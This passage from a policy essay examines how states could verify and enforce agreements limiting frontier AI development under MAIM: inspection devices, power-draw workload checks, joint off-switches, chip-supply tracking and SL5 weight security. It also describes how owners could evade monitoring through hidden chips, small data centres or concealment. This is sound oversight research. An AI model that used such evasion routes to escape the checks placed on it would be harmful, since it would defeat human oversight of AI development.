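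As of June 2026 this was a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus parts. The device would also have a serious gap for MAIM's purposes, because it would make the results of undeclared work hard to send out of a data centre but would not directly prevent the work. An intelligence recursion might run inside for months before its owner needed to send much out. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further devices for the data centre's internal network.

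Other researchers are trying to identify what work a chip is doing from the electricity it uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training was hidden among declared work for customers. Even if a method works for one chip on a test bench, it would still have to work in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who might be trying to evade it.

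*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The devices' enclosures would have to resist tampering by highly motivated governments. Inspections would therefore need some of the technology that Nevo wants to develop for guarding weights at SL5.

### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches, which would let states halt a dangerous project without breaking into it. Similarly, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. If the available methods gave too little assurance, owners would have to power down their chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

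Remote shutdown is much harder than unplugging a data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it would probably require changes to chips during manufacture, and a switch that resists a determined owner may be difficult to design. Unplugging a data centre is easy, and outsiders could probably confirm it from the site's power use, what they know of its backup generators, and perhaps its heat. But unplugging also stops any other important work at the site, so AI chips would need sites of their own, which is another reason for the separate, remote data centres on Delaney's list.

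An off-switch, unlike a secret way into a network, still works after both sides have tested it openly. The main difficulty is deciding who may use it. If both governments must agree, the owner of a dangerous project can refuse. If either can act alone, one might shut down the other's AI during an unrelated crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. An off-switch also stops only the chips connected to it, so an owner with a copy of the weights and enough hidden chips could continue the project.

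### The circularity objection

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on espionage alone. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know which projects to threaten but can get them only by making threats.

Abecassis suggests that states could escape the circle by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented and needs more research. A government would have reason to resist such blackmail, and if it gave in, its rival would have to scrutinize whatever it disclosed.

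Hendrycks and Khoja propose a different repair. States would begin with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out alone. The resulting pressure would give them a reason to accept inspections, which could then supplement espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would hurry to adopt inspections without that pressure.

This answers the objection as long as espionage works well enough to aim the first threats. If laboratories reach SL5 before inspections begin, rivals will have neither spies nor inspectors inside, and the circularity will return. A government that wants both SL5 and inspections should therefore arrange the inspections first. If a rival keeps postponing inspections while improving its security, that would be a sign that this repair is failing.

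### Drawing the red line earlier

Abecassis would draw red lines around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, so that states would not need to look inside laboratories. States would then use deterrence to prevent advanced AI development rather than try to stop it at the last moment. This repair removes most of the conflict with weight security, because a government can watch factories and power supplies without access to any laboratory's network. A laboratory could therefore protect its weights to SL5 without hiding what rivals need to monitor.

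Chip production is a good place for such a line. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if tracking failed. They judge only whether this is technically feasible, not whether governments would agree to it.

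Existing chips are harder to control. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

They also report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier for each chip, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, according to Kaplan's article for Anthropic. A patient state might therefore use 10²⁶ operations to train a model at a site too small for satellites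 to find reliably. If developers learn to do more with fewer chips, the system will lose control of hidden sites first.

Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to reach the frontier still need more chips, which makes them easier to notice.

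Governments would also have to decide what to do about data centres that already exceed the limit. A limit below their current size would require the leading companies to shut down or accept constant monitoring. A higher limit would stop only further growth, and better algorithms could make the existing chips dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines, but they would build up inspections first. The clearest sign that the limit had failed would be a frontier model from a developer whose known chips were well below it.

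### Hardening and threatening retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney's alternative combines hardening, concealment and a threat of massive retaliation. It abandons mutual vulnerability, so the United States could protect its weights as fully as possible. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article calls such threats "effective hardening" because they protect a project that has no physical defences, and considers this option plausible but destabilising.

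*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, has a milder version. It calls for the United States to deter theft of weights and attacks on AI infrastructure by credibly committing to respond, for example with economic sanctions or diplomatic measures. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, and the government would publish a short, deliberately less specific statement. Even this version conflicts with MAIM, because it would punish the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A government that wanted both would have to say it would tolerate sabotage of an intelligence recursion but not of ordinary AI projects.

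Delaney's list for people who prefer an American race includes hardening data centres, investing in distributed training, threatening severe retaliation and taking steps to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. As one such step, he considers building a rule into American AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a constraint. China would also want to check that the rule was there, and concealment and strong security would prevent that.

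This repair assumes that the United States can tell who attacked it, that China believes the threat, and that American developers can control what they build without outside pressure. It also assumes that China does not attack before the defences are finished, when its motive for sabotage could be strongest. Covert attacks that nobody could attribute would show that the threat was not working. If China hardened its own projects in the same way, the United States could neither monitor them nor easily stop them.

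### Holding SL5 in reserve

Nevo's plan to develop SL5 tools without necessarily deploying them delays the conflict with MAIM, but only if rivals believe the tools are not in use.

They could believe it about buildings, because full-scale SL5 data centres would involve many agencies and construction companies, and a rival would probably notice them. They would have less reason to believe it about software and new access rules. Nevo wants tools that can raise security rapidly, and a rival might not learn that a laboratory had installed them until its spies lost access.

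The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with a similar worry by restricting preparations as well as finished defences. Under the treaty text reproduced by FAS, each side promised not to provide a base for a nationwide defence and could have no more than 15 launchers at its test ranges. A stock of SL5 tools ready for rapid use would resemble such a base. An AI agreement could allow the tools at a few declared pilot sites, such as the small facilities Nevo recommends for running finished models, and ban them from large training sites. Inspectors would have to visit the training sites because satellites could not check for the tools.

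Domestic pressure may also make restraint hard to sustain. After a serious theft, a government that had held back security tools would come under heavy pressure to deploy them everywhere. A rival that foresaw this might distrust the restraint and either sabotage projects early, before it lost the chance, or hurry to harden its own.

### Combining the repairs

Some of these repairs work better in sequence. While negotiating inspections, a government could hold its laboratories at about SL3 and develop SL5 tools. It could first use the tools to protect inspection devices and off-switches from tampering, then extend them to the weights once those devices worked. Rivals would rely on espionage at first and on inspections later, so they would always have at least one of the two.

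The sequence takes time, and the more discreet methods would not be ready if an intelligence recursion were only months away. Governments would then have to make do with human inspectors, unplugged data centres and whatever weaknesses laboratories still had.

Hardening with threats of retaliation does not fit the sequence, because concealment would defeat the inspections. It could serve as a fallback if the rival refused inspections. Announcing the fallback would give the rival a reason to agree, but also a reason to attack before the hardening began.
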